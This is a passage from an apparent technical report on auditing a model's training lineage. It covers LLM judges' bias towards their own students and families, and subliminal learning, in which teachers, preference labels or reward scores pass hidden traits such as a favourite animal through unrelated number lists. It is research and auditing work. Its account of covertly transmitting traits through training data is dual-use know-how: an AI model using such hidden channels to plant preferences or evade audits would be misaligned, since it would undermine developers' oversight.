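Judges do not seem to recognise their own students reliably, which would have been a simple explanation of preference leakage. Li and colleagues asked each judge whether an answer came from a model trained on its text and, in a second test, which of two answers did. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. GPT-4o scored 41.0% on the first test and 52.0% on the second, Gemini 53.2% and 44.2%, and Llama 41.8% and 29.8%. Yet a small BERT classifier identified which of three students had written an answer with 82.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%.

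The two results are compatible because only the classifier had labelled examples to learn from. Li and colleagues trained it on 80% of the students' answers, labelled by student, and tested it on the rest. The judges had probably never encountered text by these students, so they had no basis for recognising the students' style, even though it was detectable. An auditor, who also lacks labelled text from comparable students, is in a similar position.

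A judge can favour its student's answers without recognising whose they are. If GPT-4o tends to prefer answers with short introductions and bold headings, and its student has learned to write that way, GPT-4o will choose the student's answers more often.

Li and colleagues tested this by having another model, Qwen3 8B, rewrite the students' answers to remove one kind of feature at a time while keeping the meaning. They used Gemini 2.0 as a judge in place of Gemini 1.5, which was no longer available.

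| Answers shown to the judges | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama 3.3 and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Without the student's style | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
| Without its formatting | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Without its wording | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Removing style nearly halved the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, but much of the favouritism in the Llama and Gemini pair remained regardless of which feature was removed. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the reductions from removing each feature add up to 22.5 points, more than the original score of 17.5, so they can't be separate contributions. The features may overlap, or rewriting by any third model may dilute the student's overall style.

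Restyling also reduces a judge's preference for its own answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measured how far a judge's win rate for its own answers exceeded the rate given by a majority vote of other models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the excess fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 after DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both sides' answers in the same style.

### Separating favour from quality

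A suspect model that writes good answers will win more comparisons under almost any judge. An auditor therefore has to estimate how much of a judge's preference for the model is due to the quality of its answers.

One way is to use human ratings. For *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine models answer 596 prompts, and three people rated each answer on six qualities, such as completeness and correctness. The same nine models then scored all the answers. The researchers, who worked at Amazon Web Services, fitted this regression:

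judge's score = α + δ + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + η + error.

The variable "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, while "family" is 1 if another model in the judge's family wrote it. The coefficient γ therefore measures self-bias. The coefficient λ measures family bias, which is a judge's favour towards models from its own developer or series after allowing for quality. The other terms account for the judge's general leniency (δ), how closely it follows human opinion (β), and differences between the six qualities (η). The constant α is the same for every judge.

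Suppose a judge scores unrelated models' answers by the rule 0.10 + 0.8 × human score. An answer with a human score of 0.90 should then get 0.82. If the judge gives equally good answers from its own family 0.85 on average, the "family" coefficient λ is the difference, 0.03. An audit would replace the "family" variable with one that is 1 for the suspect's answers, and would fit a separate coefficient for each judge.

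Spiliopoulou and colleagues found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The self-bias was only about 0.02, but most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, and those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by about 0.02. The estimates hardly changed when the study controlled for answer length or replaced the human ratings with scores from judges outside the family.

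The method is only as reliable as the human ratings. Agreement between raters averaged 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because most answers got similarly high marks. If the ratings miss a real difference in quality, the regression can wrongly count it as bias. The same error can occur when a judge rewards a feature that people don't care about and the suspect happens to have it.

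Another way is to compare several judges' verdicts on the same answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own answers.

They found that comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers is a very poor way to measure family bias, because the difference also depends on how good the answers are. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support and the other families' answers 46.0% on average, an apparent bias of 16 points. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% and the others' 50.1%, so it appeared to have no bias. But Qwen wrote the best answers in the experiment and Yi wrote the worst.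 Across the four families, this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers.

The correct way to measure favouritism is to compare how different judges rate the same answers. Qwen's answers got 54.4% support from the other three judges, 7.6 points less than from the Qwen judge. Yi's answers got 42.1% from the three judges other than Yi, also 7.6 points less than from the Yi judge. The estimated gap was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, and all four gaps were statistically significant. In a smaller set of comparisons with human verdicts, controlling for those verdicts didn't reduce the estimated favouritism.

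Awuni and colleagues also showed why each pair of answers must appear in both orders. The judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the order changed, and the Gemma judge did so in 78.8%, mainly because it tended to choose the first answer. Counting reversed verdicts as ties removes this bias but also discards any real preference in those cases, so a judge that follows position this often is poorly suited to detecting a teacher.

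### Criticism and newer measurements

Some apparent favouritism may come from a judge's difficulty with hard questions. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) looked at cases in which a judge had to choose between its own answer and a better one from another model. A judge that got the question wrong may vote for its own answer because it can't tell which is better. To separate this from favouritism, they replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model and measured how much the judge's vote changed.

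On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, for example, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average of 65.4% of the vote. It gave other models' wrong answers to the same questions 23.3 points less, and only this 23.3-point difference counts as self-preference. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, support for other models' equally poor answers accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. After subtracting this support, about half the results were no longer statistically significant.

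This criticism is aimed at studies of judges' own answers, and the preference leakage score partly avoids the problem because two judges assess the same text. But one judge may handle a question better than the other, and that difference can produce a score without any favouritism. The same control would help an auditor who finds that B often votes for the suspect's wrong answers. The auditor should check whether B votes as often for control models' wrong answers to the same questions.

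Recent models still favour their own answers when every judge ranks the same answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen series answer 620 questions from practising doctors and rank all eight answers to each. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The figure ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so an auditor can't use the same threshold for every judge. Hiding the models' names made almost no difference.

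Win rates alone would have been misleading here too. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but the other judges also usually ranked Opus first. Qwen3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of its rivals', yet placed them slightly higher than the other judges did. The choice between scores and ranks can also reverse the result. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale, but ranked them 2.22 places higher than they did, perhaps because it scores everyone's answers harshly.

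Ansari and colleagues found a similar effect, 1.27 places, when they compared judges from the same family as the model being ranked with judges from other families. They couldn't separate family bias from self-preference because each family had only two models and the average included judges ranking their own answers. They had no completed ratings by doctors, so they couldn't tell which judges' rankings were closer to clinical opinion.

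Other 2026 studies disagree about whether judges favour models from their own family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, fitted a regression to 7,489 verdicts by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 and found modest leniency towards the judge's own family. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), an apparent self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found the opposite of favouritism. GPT-5.6 Luna judged every model's answers more strictly than a Qwen judge did, and the gap was largest for GPT-6 Luna, a model from its own family.

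These studies mostly test self-preference or family bias, so they are only indirect evidence about students. Researchers who cite preference leakage have generally tried to prevent it. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses one judge for training and another for evaluation, but acknowledges that this doesn't make the models' pretraining independent. Similarly, an auditor who chooses "unrelated" judges for comparison can't assume that their pretraining is independent.

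### Working back from favour to training

Li and colleagues knew who had taught each student and measured how much the teacher favoured it. An auditor has to infer the unknown teacher from a judge's favouritism.

The auditor gives the same open-ended prompts to the suspect, several control models and, if possible, the reference model. The controls should be about as capable as the suspect and include known students of other teachers. The panel of judges consists of every candidate and a few models from other developers. Each judge compares each model's answers with those from a fixed set of rivals, seeing each pair in both orders with the models' names hidden. The auditor uses human ratings of a sample, or questions with checkable answers, to test whether the suspect and the controls are well matched in quality.

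For each candidate judge, the auditor calculates how much more often the suspect model wins under that judge than under the others, then compares the difference with the same figure for the control models. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models, uses a similar calculation to measure family bias. In this invented example, the suspected judge is B.

| Model under test | Wins under A | Wins under B | Wins under D | B's excess over the average of A and D |
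|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 55% | 66% | 56% | 10.5 points |
| Control 1 | 50% | 52% | 51% | 1.5 points |
| Control 2 | 46% | 45% | 46% | −1.0 points |
| Control 3 | 59% | 63% | 60% | 3.5 points |

Control 3 does better than the suspect under A and D, so quality doesn't explain why B gives the suspect the most wins. The suspect's excess is about nine points above the controls' average. But with only three controls, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.04, or 0.11 after the Bonferroni correction for three candidates. As in a style test, adding controls would help the auditor more than adding prompts.

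The reference model helps to rule out shared ancestry as the explanation. If the suspect's developer started from a Qwen model, a Qwen judge may favour the suspect for that reason, whichever model taught it later. Awuni and colleagues measured within-family favouritism of 3.4 to 8.4 points, about as large as the DPO score of 5.2%. Li and colleagues avoided this problem because the two students in each comparison had the same base. An auditor can do something similar by checking whether B's excess is larger for the suspect than for the reference model.

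### When the favour is missing or shared

The near-zero scores show how this inference can fail. Suppose the teacher was either GPT-4o or Llama 3.3, and the suspect was built like the students in Li and colleagues' experiment. Whichever model was the teacher, both judges would give the suspect nearly the same win rate against the other model's student, so their verdicts wouldn't identify the teacher.

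Students may carry traces of their teachers even when the score is near zero. GPT-4o may prefer some features of its own student and other features of Llama's student, so the two preferences cancel out. Adding Gemini to the panel might show only that GPT-4o and Llama both rate the suspect more highly than Gemini does.

The published preference leakage scores give a rough idea of how well favouritism could match students with teachers. If two students share a base model but have different teachers, each can be assigned to the teacher that, as judge, favours it more than the other teacher does. This method is right whenever the preference leakage score is positive. Across six pairs of judges, two base models and two benchmarks, it would be right in 20 of 24 cases, wrong in three and tied in one, whereas guessing would be right half the time. However, some of the 20 successes rest on scores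 of only 1% or 2%, and the other four cases all involve Llama. A real auditor has a harder task, with no second student from the other teacher and no guarantee that either candidate taught the suspect.

Even when a judge clearly favours a model, the teacher may have been a related model rather than the judge itself. GPT-4o favoured a model taught by its student almost as much as one it had taught directly, and the difference between the two models' scores was smaller than the effect of rewording the instructions. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured students of their sister models, so an auditor who had only those judges might name the wrong version. If every model in a series shows some favouritism, the strongest may suggest which one was the teacher, but some models may just show more favouritism in general.

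The judge may also have inherited its preference from another model. Developers often train cheap judges on the verdicts or explanations of a more capable model, and *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) warns that such judges can acquire that model's preference for its own answers. If D trained both B and the suspect, B might favour the suspect although neither had any part in training the other. B could also look unusually favourable to the suspect simply because both had trained on the same public dataset. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning two different models on the same data reduced each one's preference for its own answers over the other's.

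*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of 18 models from six families. It measured how often two models failed the same questions, giving more weight to easy ones, and how often they chose the same wrong option. Pairs that shared more errors than expected also tended to over-endorse each other's answers as judges, with rank correlations of about 0.5. Shared errors can come from distillation, but also from overlapping pretraining data or similar training methods.

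If an auditor has access to log-likelihoods, a judge's favouritism may add little evidence. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, judges gave a typical token of their own family's text a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for other families' text. Adding this difference to the regression reduced the estimated family bias by 61%. This suggests that a judge's verdict partly depends on how predictable the text is to that judge, though it doesn't prove that familiarity causes the favouritism. In Rawat and colleagues' experiment, the probability each candidate teacher gave the student's text was a much poorer guide to the real teacher than the change in the student's own likelihoods.

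## What labels and scores pass on without any text

Model B may only have picked winners or given scores. In the preference leakage experiments, judges only slightly favoured students trained on their verdicts, and other judges may favour the same features of an answer. A more distinctive trace would be a preference of B's unrelated to the answers it judged. Researchers look for such traces using lists of numbers or nonsense words, so that the meaning of the text can't convey a preference for, say, owls.

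### Subliminal learning

A trait can pass from a teacher to a student through text that has no apparent connection with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) and published the full study as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). In the main experiment, they prompted GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of answers, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the prompt had no such effect. Preferences generally passed only between models with the same base. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights, passed preferences to each other.

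Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that fits this pattern. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical weights and the teacher takes one small training step. If the student then takes a small step to imitate the teacher, whatever the text, its weights will not move against the teacher's step and will nearly always move partly in the same direction.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the effect in more detail. A prompt such as "You love cats" shifts a model's internal activations in roughly one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same internals can reproduce those numbers by learning the same shift, which also makes it favour cats. In a different model, the direction for cats affects numbers differently, so training on those numbers doesn't make it favour cats. When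 the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activations but kept the prompt, almost none of the preference passed to the student.

### Whether it depends on the fine-tuning method

Most of these experiments on open models used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The rank of the addition limits how many independent directions it can change. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer to Qwen2.5-7B was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. Transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning, or with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler training algorithm than Adam and the other adaptive methods that developers normally use for language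 models.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that the peak at middle ranks came from the choice of learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used one rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, the fully fine-tuned student also came to strongly prefer cats. Transfer also occurred with SGD when there were enough different examples.

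The choice of optimizer also matters when data is limited. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), full fine-tuning on 10,000 examples transferred a preference with SGD, but AdamW, a version of Adam, did not transfer it at any of eight learning rates. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure transfer. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) measured the probability of the trait answer instead of counting sampled answers. Training multiplied that probability by about 48 on average at rank 8, and still by about 31 at rank 256.

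The effect isn't confined to LoRA, although full fine-tuning seems to need much more data. Researchers still disagree about whether restraining the student's training prevents it. Feng and colleagues found that penalising large weight changes strengthened transfer, but *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reduced transfer by penalising changes in the student's output probabilities, most heavily at the start of training. An auditor who doesn't know the developer's settings can't predict whether a given dataset would leave such a trace.

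### A judge that only picks winners

In ordinary subliminal learning, the teacher still writes the training text. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had the student write it instead. A neutral copy of Qwen2.5-7B wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. A second copy, prompted to love a particular animal, acted as the judge. Each list's score was

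log p(list | animal prompt) − log p(list | neutral prompt).

If a list had a log-likelihood of −30.0 with the animal prompt and −30.6 with the neutral one, its score was the difference, 0.6. The highest-scoring list became the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser. The student then trained either on the winners alone with supervised fine-tuning or on the pairs with DPO.

The swapped-label control is another copy of the student, trained with winners and losers exchanged. The two copies should shift in opposite directions if the judge's labels carried the preference for cats, and in the same direction if training on number lists increases that preference regardless of the labels.

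The table shows the difference between each student's normalised score for the target animal and that of a student trained with a neutral judge. The target animal was one of five options in a multiple-choice question.

| Judge's animal | Training | Normal labels | Swapped labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Supervised | +0.90 | −0.32 | 1.22 |
| Cat | DPO | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 |
| Lion | Supervised | +1.98 | −0.28 | 2.26 |
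| Lion | DPO | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 |
| Panda | Supervised | +1.04 | −0.31 | 1.35 |
| Panda | DPO | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 |

The shifts were in opposite directions in all six cases. DPO had a much larger effect than supervised fine-tuning for cats and lions, probably because it uses the contrast between the two lists, whereas supervised fine-tuning uses only the winner. For lions, DPO on the judge's labels had a larger effect than training on lists written by a lion-loving teacher, which raised the score by 1.40. For pandas, the labels had little effect.

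The judge picks a best and a worst list from five, which allows 20 possible outcomes, so it supplies up to 4.3 bits per example rather than the one bit Magistrali and colleagues describe. This is still tiny compared with the information in a written answer. A bigger limitation is that they trained only one student for each combination of animal, method and labels, so their error bars account for variation between the 50 test questions but not between training runs. Repeating the process with the trained students widened the gap for all three animals under supervised fine-tuning and narrowed it for all three under DPO.

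The judge in this experiment also never gave a verdict in words. Magistrali and colleagues had to read its log-likelihoods under two different prompts, which a developer who buys verdicts from a web service normally can't do. In a more realistic version, the judge compared two lists and answered with the letter of the one it preferred, and the student was then trained on these choices with DPO. The student with normal labels favoured the target animal more than the student with swapped labels did on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Equal students would each lead on half the questions, so these results are the opposite of the expected effect.

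A judge that got its preference from training on a biased teacher's numbers did somewhat better. With the animal prompt added, the figures were 2%, 84% and 62%. The evidence that a preference can pass through written verdicts is therefore weak, and the reversed results may only be due to chance differences between single training runs.

A judge can also influence a student by choosing which existing examples to keep. Feng and colleagues tested logit-linear selection, which starts from a public collection of answer pairs that already have winners and losers. A model prompted to love owls scores each pair by how much the prompt increases its preference for the existing winner. The developer keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains a student on them with DPO. The scoring model changes no label and writes no text, yet students trained on its selection can come to favour owls. On one collection,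 a β of 0.02 produced almost no transfer, while raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened it. The scoring model and the student were both copies of OLMo-2-1B, so this experiment doesn't show that one company's model could influence another's.

### A judge that only gives scores

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a preference can pass through numerical scores. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning in which the student writes several answers to the same prompt and a judge scores each one. The method converts a score into a group-standardised reward:

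reward = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If a group's scores average −47 with a standard deviation of 4.6, an answer that scores −40 gets a reward of about +1.5 and one that scores −54 gets about −1.5. The reward depends only on how an answer compares with the student's other attempts, so adding ten points to every score has no effect on training.

The students were two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. They wrote lists, in groups of eight, of invented words or numbers, under rules that excluded the relevant animals' names. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model that preferred one animal because of a prompt or earlier fine-tuning. The judge scored each list by its log-likelihood.

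Such scores mostly reflect how predictable a list is, which is unrelated to animals. Suppose an elephant-loving judge gives two lists scores of −40.0 and −46.0, while a tiger-loving judge gives them −40.2 and −45.8. The average gap between the lists is 5.8 points. The preference for elephants adds 0.2 to that gap, and the preference for tigers subtracts 0.2. In the experiments, the part the judges shared made up 96% to 99.6% of their effect.

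To isolate the rest, Kim and Choi trained pairs of students with the same starting weights and prompts, but with judges that preferred different animals. After 80 training steps, they measured how much each student's log-likelihood for the first animal's name had risen relative to the second's. The transfer is half the difference between the two students' changes.

A set of runs with Llama shows why this pairing is necessary. One judge had learned to prefer shrews and the other cuttlefish. Averaged over the first eight pairs, the shrew judge's student moved towards "shrew" by 0.216, but the cuttlefish judge's student also moved towards "shrew", by 0.159. The transfer was half the difference, or 0.029. An auditor who examined only the second student would have seen a clear shift towards shrews and might have concluded that the shrew judge had trained it.

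### How often the preference got through

Kim and Choi combined two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals into 48 cells. They excluded two cells before applying any judge because too few of the student's lists followed the rules. They found transfer in 17 of the remaining 46 at a 5% false-discovery rate, which means that on average no more than about 5% of such findings should be false. All 17 were in the judge's direction, and some came from numbers-only lists. An 18th cell narrowly missed the threshold. The other 28 aren't evidence that no transfer occurred, because the effects were small and some cells had only eight pairs of students.

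A transfer of 0.035, typical of the clearer results, means that the ratio of the two names' probabilities differs between the paired students by a factor of e^(2 × 0.035), or about 1.07. If one student gives each name a 50% chance, the other gives them about 51.7% and 48.3%.

Kim and Choi tested whether the preference came from the scores by rescoring every list with both judges and giving both students the average. This kept what the judges had in common and removed only the difference between them. The transfer disappeared in both cells they tested, although the students changed as much overall as before. In two cells, they also replaced each group's scores with fixed values that kept only the order of the lists. This had no detectable effect on transfer, so a judge that ranks answers could pass on as much as one that scores them.

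These judges scored by log-likelihood, as did the one in Magistrali and colleagues' main experiment. Judges that write out their scores may pass on less of a hidden preference. Kim and Choi's students were also far smaller than commercial models, and their training was short.

### Four conditions for transfer

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, and a preference can fail to get through at any of them.

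In the first stage, emission, the judge's preference must affect its scores, which it did in 45 of the 46 cells. With invented words, judges favoured strings containing letters from their animal's name. With numbers, each animal prompt made the judge favour slightly larger or smaller values. These biases had little to do with liking the animal, since telling a judge it hated the animal left most of the number preferences unchanged.

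The next stage is absorption. The lists that the judge favours must be ones that move the student towards the same animal. For a single step, the change in the student's preference is approximately

η × Σ (reward × k),

where η is the learning rate and the sum covers all the lists. The number k measures how closely making a list more likely is linked to preferring the animal. It is positive if the two go together and negative if they conflict. Suppose that a preference for elephants raises the reward of one list by 0.1 and lowers that of another by 0.1. If k is 2 for the first list and −1 for the second, the preference contributes 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 to the sum, and the student moves towards elephants. If the judge favours the second list instead, the contribution is −0.3, and the student moves away from elephants even though the judge loves them.

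Kim and Choi also use "transfer" for the third stage, because the small steps must add up over all of training. The student's lists change as it learns, and so does the link between each list and the animal, so a push that begins in one direction can reverse. Finally, in the behaviour stage, the shift must appear in the answers the student gives.

### What an auditor could find

An auditor normally has one suspect model and no matching model trained under a different judge. Even in the shrew and cuttlefish cell, only 13 of the 16 pairs that Kim and Choi eventually trained showed transfer in the judge's direction, so a single pair could easily have misled them. Control models help, but they should be trained similarly, without the suspected preference, because *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* found that fine-tuning on text from a teacher with no special preference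 can also shift the probabilities of the traits under study.

As with favouritism, the auditor must compare candidate judges with each other, because the useful evidence is in the small part of B's scores that differs from A's and D's. Tests for reward models need several candidates for the same reason.

The most serious limitation for an auditor is that these hidden preferences may not pass between different companies' models. When Kim and Choi replaced each judge with a model from the other family, they detected no transfer in any cell. They also detected none with 8B judges, including judges from the student's own family, in eight cells where the original judge had produced transfer. The replacement judges' preferences still affected their scores, but the lists these judges favoured were different and didn't move the student towards the animal. If B is a commercial assistant and the suspect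 has a different base, the auditor should expect no subliminal trace even if B scored every answer. The search is more promising when a developer may have used the same open model as both the judge and the starting point.

The search is harder still for an auditor who sees only sampled answers. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 cells. The choice of animal appeared to shift in two, but neither result was significant after correction for multiple tests. Transfer was twice as large in a cell for sloths over lemurs as in one for warblers over slugs, yet only the warbler students' answers appeared to change. The sloth students had become more likely to produce some forms of the animal's name, but not the capitalised singular that normally begins a direct answer. An auditor with access to log-likelihoods would detect this kind of shift if they checked several forms of the name.

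Even if a shift reached the answers in full, an auditor would need about 13,000 independent answers from each model to tell 51.7% from 50% with 80% power at the 0.05 level. This assumes that the auditor already knows which two animals to compare.

An auditor would rarely know so precisely what to look for. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), Zhao and Zhong trained students on unrelated text from teachers with various favourite colours, cities and animals. In 75.3% of cases, the probability of some other option rose by a larger factor than that of the teacher's favourite. For example, training on text from a teacher that favoured emerald raised the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". Testing groups of related answers therefore makes more sense than testing a single one.

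The system prompt, the standing instruction before the user's message, also affects the results. Nief and colleagues trained a student on text from a wolf-loving teacher with Qwen's default system prompt in place. The student named wolves in 50.4% of answers under that prompt but only 12.9% without it, close to the 8.9% before training. An auditor who can set the system prompt should try several, including the developer's default.

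A real shift in behaviour can still point to the wrong judge. Kim and Choi repeated their experiment with judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, each paired with a judge that favoured the opposite or a neutral manner. Six of these 12 conditions showed transfer at the end of training, but in two of those six the student had moved against its judge's preference. A model that is politer than comparable models may therefore have been trained with a judge that favoured rudeness.

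## Testing whether a model's preferences track a reward model

Training against a reward model's scores makes high-scoring answers more common, so most of the reward model's influence is visible in the trained model's behaviour. If the developer trained the suspect model against reward model C, the answers that are more probable under the suspect than under the reference model should mostly be ones that C scores highly. An auditor can measure these differences in probability and check whether C's scores predict them better than other reward models' scores do.

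No published study appears to have trained students against several reward models and then tested whether an auditor could match each student to its reward model. The test is therefore a proposal, although researchers have tried most of its parts separately.

### Recovering a reward from two models

When a developer penalises a student for drifting from the reference model, training aims to maximise, for each prompt x, the average over the student's answers y of

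r(x,y) − β log( p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x) ).

Here r is the reward model's score, p is the student's probability for the answer, p_ref is the reference model's probability, and β is the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is called the KL divergence. It is zero if each answer has the same probability under both models, and positive otherwise.

The best possible student is

p*(y|x) = p_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

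where Z(x) is the sum of p_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no student can do better, solve this formula for the score, which gives r(x,y) = β log(p*(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Substituting that into the quantity being maximised leaves

β log Z(x) − β × KL(p, p*).

Training can't change Z(x), and the KL divergence can't be negative, so the maximum comes when the divergence is zero and p equals p*. A student at this optimum satisfies

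β log( p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x) ) = r(x,y) − β log Z(x).

The auditor can calculate the log-ratio on the left from the two models' log-likelihoods. The unknown term on the right depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the auditor compares two answers to the same prompt.

Suppose one answer has a log-likelihood of −60 under the reference model and −57 under the suspect, and a second has −45 and −46. The log-ratios are 3 and −1. With β at 0.1, the reward model must have scored the first answer 0.4 points higher. Training moved the suspect towards the first answer, although it is still much more likely to write the second.

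An outside auditor rarely knows β. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the auditor can't recover the scale of the reward from the log-ratio. Correlations don't depend on scale, so they are a natural choice for the test. But the size of the gaps between scores still affects training, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can produce different students. In the earlier example with β at 0.5, widening the gap from one point to three would move the probabilities of the two answers from 88% and 12% to 99.8% and 0.2%.

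### Where real training departs from the formula

Real training normally stops well before the optimum. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that developers usually make only a few passes through the prompts, because a student that trains for longer starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. They also prove that training is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to all the answers the student is likely to write, however accurately it ranks them. The log-ratio may then contain little of the reward even though the developer used that reward model.

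The developer may also have changed the scores or added to them, commonly with a length penalty, a check that the final answer is correct, or a second reward model. GRPO standardises rewards, which amounts to using a different β for each prompt. The right reference model is the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning, but many developers never release it. Using an earlier checkpoint would add the effects of other training, as in the likelihood test for teachers.

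Even the right reference model and a long training run wouldn't give a perfect match, because the same weights produce every answer and training can't adjust each answer's probability separately. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, showed that this can badly distort the log-ratio. They trained small models to favour four answers that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed, and used the log-ratio as a score. They also trained ordinary reward models on the same data. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward models were still perfect, but the log-ratio favoured the agreeing answer only about 2% of the time. Making one wording more probable can make other wordings with the same meaning less probable.

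That is an extreme case, since the models saw only eight fixed answers, whereas a student in reinforcement learning writes many of its own. It is still a good reason to expect only a modest correlation with the true reward model, and to test with answers the suspect might write.

Reference solutions would be a poor substitute. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compared two ways of training Qwen2-7B on a set of mathematics problems. The likelihood the model assigned to the reference solutions identified the problems it had trained on much better after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The reward never used the reference solutions, so it did not specifically train the model to make them more likely.

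### Why one correlation proves little

An auditor can calculate a log-ratio for any two models and treat it as a reward, so a sensible-looking reward is not evidence that the developer used a reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, calculated one for Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, with Gemma as the reference. They asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. The implied reward was highest for "Freedom" and second-lowest for "Love", just above a formatting mark. Meta didn't make Llama by training Gemma against anything, even though the result looks like a reward for valuing independence over affection. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows how to recover a reward from a model that has only had supervised fine-tuning.

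A positive correlation with C is also weak evidence that C shaped the suspect. Developers train most assistants to be helpful and clear, and most reward models score such answers highly, so almost any assistant's log-ratio will correlate with almost any reward model's scores. The overlap between judges can be very large, as it was in the experiments on hidden preferences. An auditor who tests the null hypothesis that the suspect has no correlation with C would therefore reject it for nearly every model. The useful null hypothesis is that the suspect tracks C no more closely than it tracks comparable reward models.

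Some tests of whether one model descends from another can use a much cleaner null hypothesis. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) built on the tendency of language models to remember the last part of their training data best. They measured whether a suspect model gave higher likelihoods to examples that another developer's model had seen later in training. That developer had put the examples in random order, so an independent model's likelihoods could be related to the order only by chance. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six of the more than 40 models that did descend from the developer's model. A reward model's scores have no comparable randomness. A suspect that wasn't trained with C may still resemble it because both learned from the same public preference data, and the auditor can only estimate that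 similarity from other reward models.

### Comparing candidate reward models

The auditor starts with several hundred prompts like those the developer probably used, and collects perhaps eight answers to each, half from the suspect and half from the reference model. For every answer, the auditor calculates the log-ratio and scores it with C and several control reward models.

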